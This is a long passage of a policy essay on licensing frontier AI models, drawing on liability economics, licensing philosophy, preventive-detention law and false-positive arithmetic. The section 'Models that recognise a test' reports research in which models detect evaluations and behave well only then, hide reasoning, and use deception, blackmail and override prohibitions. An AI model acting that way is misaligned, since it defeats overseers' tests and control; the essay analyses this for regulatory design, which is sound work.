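A licence could apply when a company trains a model, when its own staff start to use it, or when it offers the model to customers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out these options in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They discussed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They were wary of imposing either on the systems that existed then, because the burden might be out of proportion to the risk. They reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control.

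A release licence is the more familiar kind, since it works like drug approval, but Anderljung and colleagues saw gaps in it. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release. Companies try out models on staff and paid testers first, and they may never release some models, instead using them to produce inventions to sell. Internal use, which a release licence doesn't cover, has become more important since 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies.

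American law already restricts some research for similar reasons. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, carry out security assessments and admit inspectors.

Salvador's detailed scheme for licensing in several stages borrows mainly from the FAA. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company planned to train with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted. After reporting its plans, the company would apply for authorisation to train. Its application would cover the model's design and data, a timetable, safety measures, data centre security, and forecasts of the model's abilities at successive points in training. Companies would have some reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's abilities would mean paying for unnecessary safeguards,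 while underestimating them might lead officials to halt the training partway.

During training, the agency would specify the requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to test each one. The company would then run the experiments on the finished model. If the results satisfied the agency, it would issue a deployment card stating the conditions under which the company could offer the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe after release.

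| Stage | What officials can examine | What a refusal can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, forecasts, security of the data centre | Theft or misuse of a model that would otherwise exist | The model does not exist yet, so its abilities are a guess |
| Internal use | The finished model and the company's controls on it | Accidents and misuse inside the company | Officials may not know that the use is happening |
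| Release | Test results on the finished model | Misuse by customers | Theft and internal accidents may already have happened |

A training licence is the hardest of these to justify, because the developer has not yet exposed anyone to danger and officials have only forecasts to rely on. It is easier to justify if it covers only security, because officials can inspect a data centre now. Internal use is hard to detect. Salvador names unapproved internal deployment among the main challenges for the scheme and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report it.

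### Why not wait and sue?

The main alternative to a licence is to let developers go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares the two approaches for accidents in general. He asks who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

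The developer has built the model and watched it work, so it is usually better placed than an official to choose precautions. This mostly favours liability over licensing, though a government may have secret intelligence about groups trying to make weapons. The difficulty of bringing a lawsuit favours licensing. If an attacker used two chatbots and a textbook, the victims might never be able to show which of them made the difference. It is less clear which system would cost less to run. Courts become involved only after something goes wrong, while a licensing office must examine every applicant, but there would be few frontier developers to examine.

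The injurer's ability to pay may matter most. Shavell (1983) formalises this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a firm with assets y cannot lose more than y, and it pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y).

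Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, equivalent to 10,000 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million, and a $50 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs society. Suppose also that the developer has $20 billion in assets and would certainly face a lawsuit. Because it can lose at most $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $20 million in expectation, and a firm that considers only its own finances will skip it.

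The firm would need assets of at least $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. If victims had only a 50% chance of claiming successfully, a firm worth $100 billion would only break even. A large technology group might have enough assets where a start-up would not, unless the group had put its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets.

A licence avoids the problem because the firm must take the precaution before it may operate, regardless of its assets. But the calculation assumes that the regulator knows what the precaution is worth. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell firms apart and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Suppose a second developer's model could do only $10 billion of harm, with the same probability. Its expected harm is $10 million, so a $50 million precaution would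 waste $40 million. Requiring the precaution of both developers still gains $10 million overall, because it gains $50 million from the first. If there were two low-risk developers for each high-risk one, the same rule would lose $30 million for every three developers.

An individual licence could do better than a uniform standard if officials could learn from applications which developers were low-risk and which were high-risk. This is perhaps the best economic argument for reversing the burden of proof, since doing so gives a low-risk developer a reason to reveal what it knows. A high-risk developer would try to look like a low-risk one, so officials would still have to check what applicants told them.

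In Shavell's 1983 model, it is generally best to combine liability with regulation and to set the required standard lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. If firms have too few assets to pay damages or are too unlikely to be sued, the threat no longer has this effect, and regulation alone does as well as the combination.

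### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages are meant to compensate victims and to make people careful beforehand. They cannot compensate the dead, and Malgieri and Pasquale think some of the wrongs AI may cause are too serious for any later payment to put right. Liability can still deter, because a company may take care to avoid a ruinous judgment. But the threat fails if the disaster would leave no working courts, or if it would bankrupt the company many times over, since liability then gives the developer no more reason to avoid killing a million people than to avoid killing enough to bankrupt it.

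Supporters of stronger liability can reply that lawmakers should fix the incentive directly, by extending liability to investors and business partners or by making each developer show that it can pay damages. If developers had to carry insurance for the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge one that skipped the precaution at least $100 million to cover the expected loss. The premium should fall almost to nothing if the developer took the precaution, so it would willingly spend the $50 million to do so, and no official would have to decide whether its model was safe.

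For moderate harms, insurance seems better than a licence, since insurers have their own money at stake and competing insurers may judge a model differently. The case is weaker for catastrophes, because few insurers could pay $100 billion and nobody has the loss records needed to set a price. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the developer could not operate, so private insurers would in effect be refusing it a licence. Setting a premium would also depend on whether anyone could test the model, which is a problem for regulators too.

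### LaFollette's test for a fair licence

In *Licensing Parents*, the philosopher LaFollette (1980) gives a general account of when the state should require licences. He notes that we license drivers and doctors because they can seriously hurt others and need competence to avoid doing so. He argues that any activity of this kind is a proper subject for licensing, and that the state ought, all things considered, to license it if there is also a reliable way to find out who is competent. LaFollette thinks raising children passes all these tests. Many readers have resisted that conclusion but found it hard to say what is wrong with the criteria.

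The argument also answers the complaint that a refusal violates the applicant's rights. People have a right to drive only if they are competent, so the state does not wrong incompetent drivers by refusing them a licence. By the same reasoning, a developer would have a right to release models that it can keep reasonably safe. But some competent drivers panic and fail their test. LaFollette accepts that licensing will sometimes turn such people away, and wants them to be able to reapply easily and repeatedly.

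Frontier AI development could harm others if the dangers that lawmakers have in mind are real. It also takes competence, both to make a model behave as intended and to protect it from theft. The difficulty is testing that competence reliably.

LaFollette requires only that the test be moderately reliable and exclude the very bad. Examiners have to identify people who are likely to abuse or neglect a child, not decide who would make an excellent parent. An AI regulator could likewise look for flagrant dangers without making fine comparisons between good models. But LaFollette also says that if the procedures are faulty enough, the state should stop regulating the activity by licence until better ones are available. Supporters of AI licensing who rely on the argument have to accept this condition too.

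In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. A year later Salvador listed both the requirements and the experiments to test them among the unsolved problems. Amodei explains that Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws because it was unclear how best to test for the risks, and that by 2026 the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. His essay proposes compulsory testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

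The four areas are not equally easy to test. An examiner can test cyber risk by giving a model access to a practice network and seeing whether it breaks in. Loss of control is harder to test because a model might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In biology, the examiner cannot let anyone complete the attack and must infer the danger from safer tasks. Arguably, AI meets LaFollette's condition for some cyber risks but does not yet clearly meet it for loss of control. This leaves open how often such tests go wrong and how many licences a just system may wrongly refuse.

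The comparison with aircraft and drugs, which supporters of licensing often make, helps them less on the burden of proof than on other questions. Chemists already knew how to test for poison in 1937, and a laboratory of the American Medical Association found it in Massengill's product when it finally ran a test, so Congress was only making companies do something that was known to be possible. FAA examiners can load a prototype wing and fly the plane in bad weather, and the approved plane will have the same use in five years. A frontier model may become more dangerous after approval, when users connect it to new tools. Drug trials work because the patients in them resemble later patients. AI testers have no comparable sample of future attackers, who would be looking for whatever the testers missed.

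Licensing the company instead of the activity, one of two options that Anderljung and colleagues mention, may avoid part of this problem. A company licence would examine the developer's security, staff and procedures for handling bad results. This is closer to a driving test, and inspectors already know how to judge much of it. It might therefore be fair to license developers before it is fair to require approval of each model. A good company can still build a dangerous model, though, so the licence would offer only partial protection.

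LaFollette also suggests how to build a test where none exists. Researchers could give all prospective parents a set of tests, follow them for some years, and find out which results predicted abuse. Disclosure laws could let researchers do something similar for AI by comparing a model's test results with later incident reports. That should work for fraud and ordinary hacking, but it cannot work for catastrophes, because several would have to happen before researchers could tell which results predicted them.

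### Prices, capture, delay and political pressure

Even where a fair test exists, a licence imposes costs on people outside the dispute. Cohen, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to LaFollette's proposal, observes that licensing lets professionals charge higher prices by limiting competition. An AI licence could do the same, because a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over millions of customers and a small rival cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for government checks on releases, and it is natural to be suspicious when companies ask for a rule that would burden their competitors more than themselves.

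Supporters usually reply that the rules would apply only to the biggest developers. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with systems that affect more than a million people. Salvador relies on the computing threshold and notes that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train in 2024. The licence application would hardly be the main obstacle for a company able to pay that. Anderljung and colleagues add that governments could subsidise smaller firms' compliance costs.

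These replies work for now, but a threshold set at the right level today may not stay right. Salvador reports that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was outperforming a leading 2021 model with 280 billion. If small models become dangerous, regulators will have to choose between missing them and bringing small companies into the system. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that a start-up can build a high-risk product, so they prefer giving small firms lighter duties to exempting them completely.

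A related worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This may happen especially when the industry knows more than the regulator and officials hope to work there later. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the risk and list remedies including independent experts, a waiting period before former officials can join companies they regulated, and rotation of staff between posts. Rotation is difficult, however, when only a few people understand the subject and most of them work for the applicants.

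Delay is the drawback of licensing that opponents can most easily quantify. In the worked case above, the precaution was worth a net $50 million to society. If the model brings its users $10 million of benefit a day, a delay of more than five days for review outweighs that gain. The example shows that slow licensing can do more harm than the risk it controls, though a larger danger would justify a longer review, and Hansson's warning about averaging rare and extreme events applies here too.

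Drug approval is a discouraging precedent because it is slow. Amodei writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe, and wants regulators to speed it up. In the same essay, Amodei names drugs, along with cars and aircraft, as a model for regulating AI. The two positions are compatible if AI testing can be much faster than a clinical trial, which seems likely because testers don't have to wait for patients to recover. Even so, when Salvador wrote, developers were releasing a new generation of models every one to two years, and a review as long as the FDA's final stage of six to ten months would take up a large part of that time. Salvador proposes that officials work alongside the developer from the start, so that less remains to be done at the end.

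Licensing might also encourage some projects. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that firms may hold back from useful activities because courts make mistakes and their decisions are hard to predict. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk. This would help an AI developer only if courts gave it some credit for holding a licence. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would remove the reason Shavell gives for doing more than the minimum.

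Political pressure is harder to guard against. An official who can withhold permission can ask for something in return, and the applicant may comply, leaving no formal refusal for a court to review. Loesel's account of how Chinese regulators withhold approval is an example. Amodei replies that an American power to block releases should cover only the four named dangers and include protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. LaFollette relies on appeals and the chance of getting a different examiner next time. These give a driver some protection, but a frontier developer would probably face the same small office with every model.

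A deadline would help against both delay and pressure, since officials could no longer block a model by putting off a decision. But if models could go on sale automatically once the deadline passed, an understaffed office would let through models that nobody had examined, so the legislature would have to pay for enough examiners. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could help to fund them, but an agency that depended on fees from a handful of companies might find it awkward to refuse one of them a licence.

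## What preventive detention shows about restraint based on prediction

A regulator that blocks a model's release after a bad test result is acting on a forecast, and some forecasts are wrong. A false positive is a person or model that officials judge dangerous but that would have caused no harm. Much of the debate about false positives concerns preventive detention, where researchers have also measured how often forecasts are wrong. The writers on detention were not discussing AI developers, so applying their work to developers is an inference.

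### The presumption of harmlessness

The presumption of harmlessness requires the state to treat a person as posing no danger until there is good reason to think otherwise, much as the presumption of innocence protects people against accusations about the past. The idea owes much to *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud and Young, 1981), the report of a British task force on "dangerous" offenders. Floud and Young criticised the usual methods of predicting danger for their high margin of error, which made protective confinement more unjust than it already was. They still thought the state could use such confinement under a statute that defined "grave harm", limited which offenders were eligible and provided for appeals. In *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, Bottoms and Brownsword (1982) considered Floud and Young's work an improvement on three earlier British papers but found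 significant errors of logic in it.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer comes close to saying that error is the only problem with preventive detention, and that better forecasts would solve it. He doubts that detaining someone before a crime would be any worse than punishing them afterwards, if officials could be as certain of the future crime as a court must be of a past one. Walen (2013), in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, a review of the essay collection in which Schauer made this argument, calls the thesis radical because it leaves out choice. Unlike someone who has already chosen to commit a crime, a person who is only likely to commit one can still decide not to.

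Walen argues that the state owes people who can answer for their choices a presumption that they will choose rightly, and that presuming otherwise is disrespectful even when the odds support it. This is a moral claim about how to treat people and does not depend on any theory of free will. Walen allows one exception, for imminent harm that the state cannot prevent in any other way. If the police can watch a dangerous person and arrest them for an attempt before anyone gets hurt, the state must do that instead. Antony Duff, another contributor to the collection, holds a similar view and accepts that citizens of a liberal democracy must therefore live with some risk that others will commit crimes against them.

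Victor Tadros used to agree with Duff but changed his mind. Tadros points out that we restrain children because of predictions about what they will do, and asks why adults should be different. He also imagines a hostel whose guests are mostly black. On a freezing night, a man with a reputation for racism and violence asks for a bed, and Jane, who decides whom to admit, has good reason to think he may attack someone. If she turns him away, he may become seriously ill from the cold. Most people would think it permissible for her to refuse. Tadros adds that we would be at least as willing to exclude the man if he were responsible for his actions as if he were psychotic, which is a problem for the view that responsible people have a special claim to be trusted.

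Walen replies that Jane has a duty to her guests but no equal duty to the man outside, whereas the state owes as much concern to the people it detains as to their possible victims. Walen also suspects that the man's past violence is the main reason Jane may exclude him. If he had only expressed hateful views without acting on them, it would be less clear that she could exclude him so easily. This seems right, and it suggests that people can lose the presumption through what they have done.

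The objection from respect applies when a regulator refuses a company an AI licence because it expects the executives to cut corners, since the regulator is then presuming that responsible people will choose badly. The objection doesn't apply when the regulator refuses because the model gave a tester working instructions for a weapon, since that refusal involves no judgement about anyone's character.

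### What the Supreme Court has allowed

von Hirsch describes confining people to prevent predicted crimes as rather foreign to our traditions of justice, in which a person loses liberty only on a finding of guilt for a past offence. American law nevertheless makes exceptions. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets judges hold some defendants before trial because they are dangerous, even if they are unlikely to flee. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, relied largely on wiretaps, and offered witnesses who would link Salerno to two murder conspiracies. The trial judge ordered detention. An appeals court held that the Constitution forbids a total loss of liberty simply to prevent future crimes, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

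The majority regarded the detention as regulation rather than punishment because Congress meant it to prevent crime and it was not excessive for that purpose. The majority relied heavily on the law's safeguards. The law applies only to people arrested for certain very serious offences. Prosecutors must show probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the crime, and must persuade a neutral judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. Defendants can have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. The judge must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the decision quickly. The Court decided only that the law could sometimes operate validly, so it did not approve every detention under it.

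These conditions may be weaker than they look. Ferzan observes in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014) that the decision lets a court treat the indictment itself as evidence that the defendant will commit another offence.

In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that allowed the indefinite confinement of "sexually violent predators", including people who had already served their sentences. Leroy Hendricks had repeatedly abused children since the 1950s and was about to leave prison after nearly ten years. He told the jury that he could not control the urge when he was under stress, and that the only sure way to stop was "to die". The Court upheld his confinement by five votes to four.

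The majority wrote that a finding of dangerousness, "standing alone", is ordinarily not enough to justify indefinite commitment. Kansas also had to prove a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made the person likely to offend, and to produce evidence of past sexual violence. A jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a court had to review the case every year. The abnormality requirement was meant to limit confinement to people who are dangerous beyond their control, and so to answer the objection that the state ignores their power to choose well. It is doubtful that the requirement does this. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, notes that "mental abnormality" is not a recognised psychiatric concept, and thinks legislatures adopted the phrase mainly to avoid constitutional trouble.

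Neither decision allowed the state to detain a competent adult with no charge or record because of a forecast alone, although the *Salerno* majority cited older decisions that allowed the government to detain enemy aliens in wartime. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model on much weaker grounds. The developer need not be suspected of any offence, and adequate evidence is enough to support a provisional order. That does not make the section unconstitutional, because both cases concerned physical freedom. But the *Salerno* safeguards are useful for designing a fair hearing for a developer, particularly the neutral judge, since under section 8 the official who makes the forecast also issues the order.

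### How a person loses the presumption

The two decisions allow detention in particular circumstances but give no general account of who may be detained. Walen and Ferzan have each proposed such an account, and both start from the idea that the state must respect people's capacity to choose.

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, makes a serious conviction the basis for preventive detention. Just as a criminal can lose the right to liberty as a punishment, a person convicted of a very serious crime, or of a string of serious crimes, can lose the right to be presumed law-abiding. Walen calls this the lost status view. The loss lasts for a set period, which can be longer than the prison term. If a court sentences someone to ten years in prison and removes the presumption for fifteen, the state could continue to detain that person as dangerous for five years after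 the prison term. On this view, the detention would respect their autonomy because they brought the loss of status on themselves.

On Walen's view, the state cannot detain a responsible person who is plainly preparing a first crime unless the harm is imminent. Ferzan's *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) tries to fill this gap between criminal law, which requires a crime, and civil commitment, which requires a mental illness. Legislatures have tried to fill it by criminalising earlier and earlier steps towards a crime. Ferzan thinks these steps deserve little or no punishment, and draws on the ethics of self-defence instead.

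If a man points a gun at you and says he will kill you, you may shoot him, and he cannot complain that he might have missed or changed his mind. By culpably threatening you, he has given up his right against your acting on the prediction that he will fire. Now suppose an enemy pushes an innocent man down a well on top of you, and you will die unless you destroy the falling man with a ray gun. Perhaps you may, because it seems unfair to make you put his life before yours, but he has given up no right. Ferzan argues that the state stands in the same position towards a would-be criminal as you do towards the gunman.

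To be liable to this kind of interference, a person must, without excuse, intend harm or be willing to risk it unjustifiably, and must have acted on that state of mind. The state can then impose measures short of confinement, such as supervision or limits on what the person possesses and where they work. It must lift them once the person no longer has the culpable aim. Although this would be a civil process, Ferzan tentatively favours requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

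### A developer with a clean record

Under Walen's theory, a company that has committed no serious crime keeps the presumption, however alarming officials find its plans. Officials could watch it closely and prosecute it for breaking the law, but could stop it by force only if harm were imminent and nothing else would work. This standard is demanding for AI because policing may not be a real alternative to force. The police can follow a suspect and intervene at the last moment, but they cannot retrieve model weights after the company has published them. The release may therefore be the last chance to act, even if the attack the model makes possible is a year away. Someone who accepts Walen's exception could reasonably stretch "imminent" to cover the last moment when prevention is possible.

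A conviction also fits a company less well than it fits a person. Executives can leave a convicted company and start another with a clean record, and a convicted company can replace everyone responsible for the crime. If people lose the presumption because they have shown contempt for the law, the loss should probably follow the executives to the new company.

Ferzan's theory depends on present conduct, so a clean record gives a developer no protection. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model can help amateurs make a pathogen, and the executives hide the results and prepare to launch. They do not want anyone to die, but they are willing to risk it without justification, and they have begun to act. On Ferzan's account, they could not complain if the state stopped the launch. The state would have to prove what they knew, and it would need access to internal documents to do so. Disclosure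 duties and protection for whistleblowers would therefore matter even to a legislature that rejected licensing.

A careful company that unknowingly builds an equally dangerous model is more like the man falling down the well. It has forfeited no rights, though the state may still be allowed to stop it if the public cannot fairly be asked to bear the danger. Under both Walen's theory and Ferzan's, a careful developer would keep a claim against restraint. Neither theory supports making every developer wait for permission, since most applicants will not have been convicted or taken any culpable step. A general licensing requirement needs some other justification, such as the harm principle or the comparison with quarantine.

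### The Baxstrom patients

These theories are about whom the state may restrain if it can identify who is dangerous. The Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether psychiatrists could do this. It led New York to move nearly 1,000 patients from two secure hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. Researchers normally cannot learn what detained people would have done outside, because they are still detained, but here the court had overridden the usual judgements about who was too dangerous to move.

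The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed 967 of these patients for about four and a half years. The state had considered them among its most dangerous mental patients and had held them for an average of 14 years. Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20%, or roughly 190 people, assaulted anyone in that time, even counting attacks that caused no injury. Only 24 went back to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970.

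The figures do not show what would have happened if everyone had gone home. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half were in civil mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Staff in the civil hospitals may have prevented some assaults, and the patients were older than when the state first confined them. But the study shows that most of the patients did not need the security of the hospitals they had left.

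Another study by Cocozza and Steadman tested the predictions more directly by comparing New York defendants whom two court-appointed psychiatrists had rated dangerous with others they had rated not dangerous. All faced felony charges but were unfit to stand trial. Over three years, police arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" group for violent crimes (13 of 96) and 16% of the released "non-dangerous" group (11 of 70). In their first hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" patients were assaultive, compared with 36% of the others. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the ratings were of almost no use to the courts in predicting who would be violent.

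Steadman discusses one apparent success, by Harry Kozol's team in Massachusetts. Only 8% of the patients whom the team recommended for release went on to commit violent offences, compared with 34.7% of those whom courts released against its advice. However, some patients in the higher-risk group had been free for much longer, so they had more time to offend. Even if the figures are right, the team was wrong about nearly two-thirds of the patients released against its advice.

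These studies are about fifty years old, and statistical tools have since replaced much of the guesswork, but Steadman's explanation of why the errors lasted so long is still relevant. When a psychiatrist releases someone who then kills, newspapers report it, but a harmless person who stays locked up can never prove the psychiatrist wrong. AI regulators would face the same imbalance. The public would blame them for approving a model that helped with an attack, while nobody could show that a model they had blocked would have been harmless.

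### How many safe models a test would block

An accurate test can still produce mostly false positives if danger is rare. Suppose companies submit 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and officials block every model it flags. On average, they would block 9 dangerous models and about 50 that are not dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
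|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Released | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Officials block about 58 models, and only 9 of them are dangerous. The test is unlikely to misclassify any one safe model, but there are so many safe models that officials block about 5.5 of them for each dangerous one.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm prevented, in expectation, by blocking a dangerous model, less any benefits that model would have brought. Let C be what people lose when officials block a safe one. Ignoring the cost of testing, blocking pays if 9H is greater than 49.5C, which means that H must be more than 5.5 times C. More generally, if d is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of these that the test catches, and f the share of safe models it wrongly flags, blocking pays when

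H/C > f(1 − d) / (s × d).

If blocking a safe model costs $100 million, blocking a dangerous one must prevent at least $550 million of harm. Blocking a model that would cause a major epidemic easily meets that threshold, but blocking one with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage does not, because its expected harm is $100 million.

The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous and the test is no better, officials block about 55 safe models for each dangerous one, and H must be 55 times C. Nobody knows the true share, and a regulator that blocks every flagged model will learn little about it, for the reason Steadman gives.

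Better evidence can greatly reduce the number of safe models blocked. If officials apply a second, equally good test to the 58.5 flagged models and block only those that fail again, they will block 8.1 dangerous models and about 2.5 safe ones. However, 1.9 dangerous models will get through instead of one. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which they would not be if the same harmless quirk triggered both tests.

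### Why the break-even point does not settle the matter

Alexander Brooks and Nigel Walker, whom Meyerson quotes, would decide by this calculation alone. They argue that wrongly releasing a violent offender is much worse than wrongly confining a harmless one, so society should accept many mistaken confinements. On this view, H is large, C is small, and a ratio of 5.5 is acceptable.

Meyerson thinks they have this backwards. An innocent person has a right that the state not convict them, and this right takes priority over the state's duty to save people from criminals it has failed to catch, so we do not accept whatever number of wrongful convictions produces the best total result. Meyerson holds that the same is true of confinement for public safety, whatever the law calls it. The state may still act on evidence short of certainty, but its procedures must place most of the risk of error on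 the community. Raising the value of C would not capture this, because large enough gains elsewhere could still outweigh it.

One reply is that criminal courts also convict on probabilities and sometimes get it wrong. Meyerson answers with a case devised by Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, and afterwards nobody can tell who hid. If prosecutors charge one of them, John, the chance that he is guilty is 96%, yet hardly anyone would convict him on that figure alone. The figure is based on the group rather than on anything John did, and a single new fact about him could overturn it. He cannot challenge it either, because 24 of the 25 prisoners are guilty whatever he says. We might convict him at the same 96% if it were based on an eyewitness identification and a motive.

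Forecasts of violence resemble the case against John. A psychiatric score shows how often people with similar histories have offended, so using it to confine someone means treating them as a typical member of that group. Clinicians who rely on their own judgement do the same less openly, since they compare the patient with others they have known.

Meyerson accepts some rules that rely on generalisations. Minimum driving ages, retirement ages for pilots and restrictions on certain breeds of dog burden some people who pose no danger, and we accept this for practical reasons. Weighing these burdens against a rule's benefits becomes illegitimate when the rule invades a fundamental interest such as liberty or privacy, uses an invidious classification such as race, or denies people the chance to choose well.

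A company's interest in selling a model is usually closer to the pilot's interest in working for another year than to a prisoner's interest in freedom. A rights theorist like Meyerson could therefore accept more false positives among models than among people. She could have reason to be more cautious if the restriction also suppressed speech, or if a government used danger as a pretext for punishing a company it disliked. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, would go further and use the principles that govern punishment as a benchmark for preventive measures aimed at particular people. On either view, it matters to the developer of a wrongly blocked model whether officials took reasonable steps to avoid the mistake, so a favourable ratio does not excuse them from looking more closely at the 58 models.

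### Testing a model instead of a person

AI differs most from detention in that a model can be examined more closely than a person. Nobody can examine a decision that a person has not yet made, but testers can run a model thousands of times on the same task, change one detail, run it again and compare the results. Unlike a person, a model has no claim to be presumed harmless, so testing it is not disrespectful.

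This also makes it easier to avoid relying on evidence like the figure against John. A law that blocked every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would treat each one as a typical member of a group. An official who blocked a model knowing only that it had failed the hypothetical test would be doing the same, since 85% of the models that fail it are safe. But if the examiners have records showing how this particular model broke into a practice network, the developer can dispute the set-up, repeat the test and offer another explanation. Officials can fairly use a computing threshold to choose which models to examine, and a failed test can justify a closer investigation, but they should have evidence about the particular model before they block it.

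Another advantage of licensing is that a developer can change its model and apply again. A prisoner whom a psychiatrist has labelled dangerous can do little about the reasons for that label, and some factors in a common risk score, such as separation from parents in childhood, can never change. Reapplication reduces C, because a false positive causes a delay instead of a permanent loss. If a safe model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a day and a retest clears it after two weeks, the mistake costs $140 million. At a ratio of 5.5 safe models blocked for each dangerous one, blocking would then be worthwhile if it prevented at least $770 million of harm per dangerous model.

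But testing a model does not remove the need to predict human choices. A model that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous only if somebody wants to make one and has the materials and skill. Officials therefore have to estimate how many users will attempt an attack, and they know even less about these people than psychiatrists knew about the Baxstrom patients. Blocking the model also restricts the large majority of users, who would never misuse it.

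Walen's objection has less force against licensing than against detention. A regulator can expect one user in ten million to attempt an attack without presuming that any particular user will, and nobody loses their freedom of movement. Still, if a developer can identify and exclude the few users who give cause for suspicion, that would respect the others more than withholding the model from everyone. The developer could not exclude anyone once the weights were public.

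### Models that recognise a test

People sometimes behave well while others are assessing them. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital assessed Hendricks as "safe to be at large" and discharged him, and shortly afterwards he assaulted two more children.

Models can create the same problem. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law, and doubts that anyone can yet verify their obedience. The paper cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues as showing that capable models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour to pass. Models may also leave the real basis for an action out of their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not a complete check. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, agents used deception and blackmail without any hostile instructions, and often overrode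 explicit prohibitions. Hernandez Delgado calls the risk "performative compliance", in which a model has learnt to appear law-abiding under evaluation and behaves harmfully only when oversight weakens.

These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they do not measure how often a model that passes its tests goes on to cause harm among real customers, which is the figure we need for the arithmetic. Researchers also chose the situations they put the models in, and customers may rarely create similar ones.

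Even so, the possibility changes the hypothetical results. Suppose that half of the nine dangerous models the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test then catches an average of 4.5 dangerous models and misses 5.5, while still blocking 49.5 safe ones. Officials block 11 safe models for each dangerous one, so H must be more than 11 times C for blocking to be worthwhile. A second test would not help much if the same models recognised that one too. The missed models may also be the more capable ones, because recognising a test and hiding a plan takes some ability.

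A failed test of dangerous ability is therefore better evidence than a pass. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, it has the skill to do so. If it does not, it may lack the skill, the testers may have given it the wrong tools, or it may have held back. This difference is a reason to require officials to point to a failed test before they block a model, rather than require developers to prove safety by passing one. A pass may prove little, and requiring one would delay every safe model as well. The difference is smaller for tests of a model's inclinations, since a model that misbehaves in an artificial scenario might never do so in ordinary use.

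Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark to detect models that comply only in some contexts, monitoring after deployment, and limits on what a model can do. Monitoring would let officials correct both kinds of mistake, by restricting a model that turned out to be dangerous and by lifting restrictions on one that turned out to be safe. Monitoring works only while the developer still controls the model, so the case for relying on a test before release, despite its false positives, is strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish.

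## Release approval and the rule against prior restraint

When officials test a model before its release and refuse to clear it, nobody outside the company can use it. US courts presume that a prior restraint on speech violates the First Amendment. If all or part of a model counts as speech, courts could strike down a release-approval law even if its tests were accurate.

### From Blackstone to the hydrogen bomb

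In 1526 an English church court summoned Thomas Berthelet, a printer, over a bishop's sermon in favour of burning heretical books. The sermon was unobjectionable. Berthelet's offence, as Michael Meyerson explains in *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* (2001), was to print it before the bishop had approved it. (Michael Meyerson is an American law professor, not the Meyerson who wrote on compulsory measures.)

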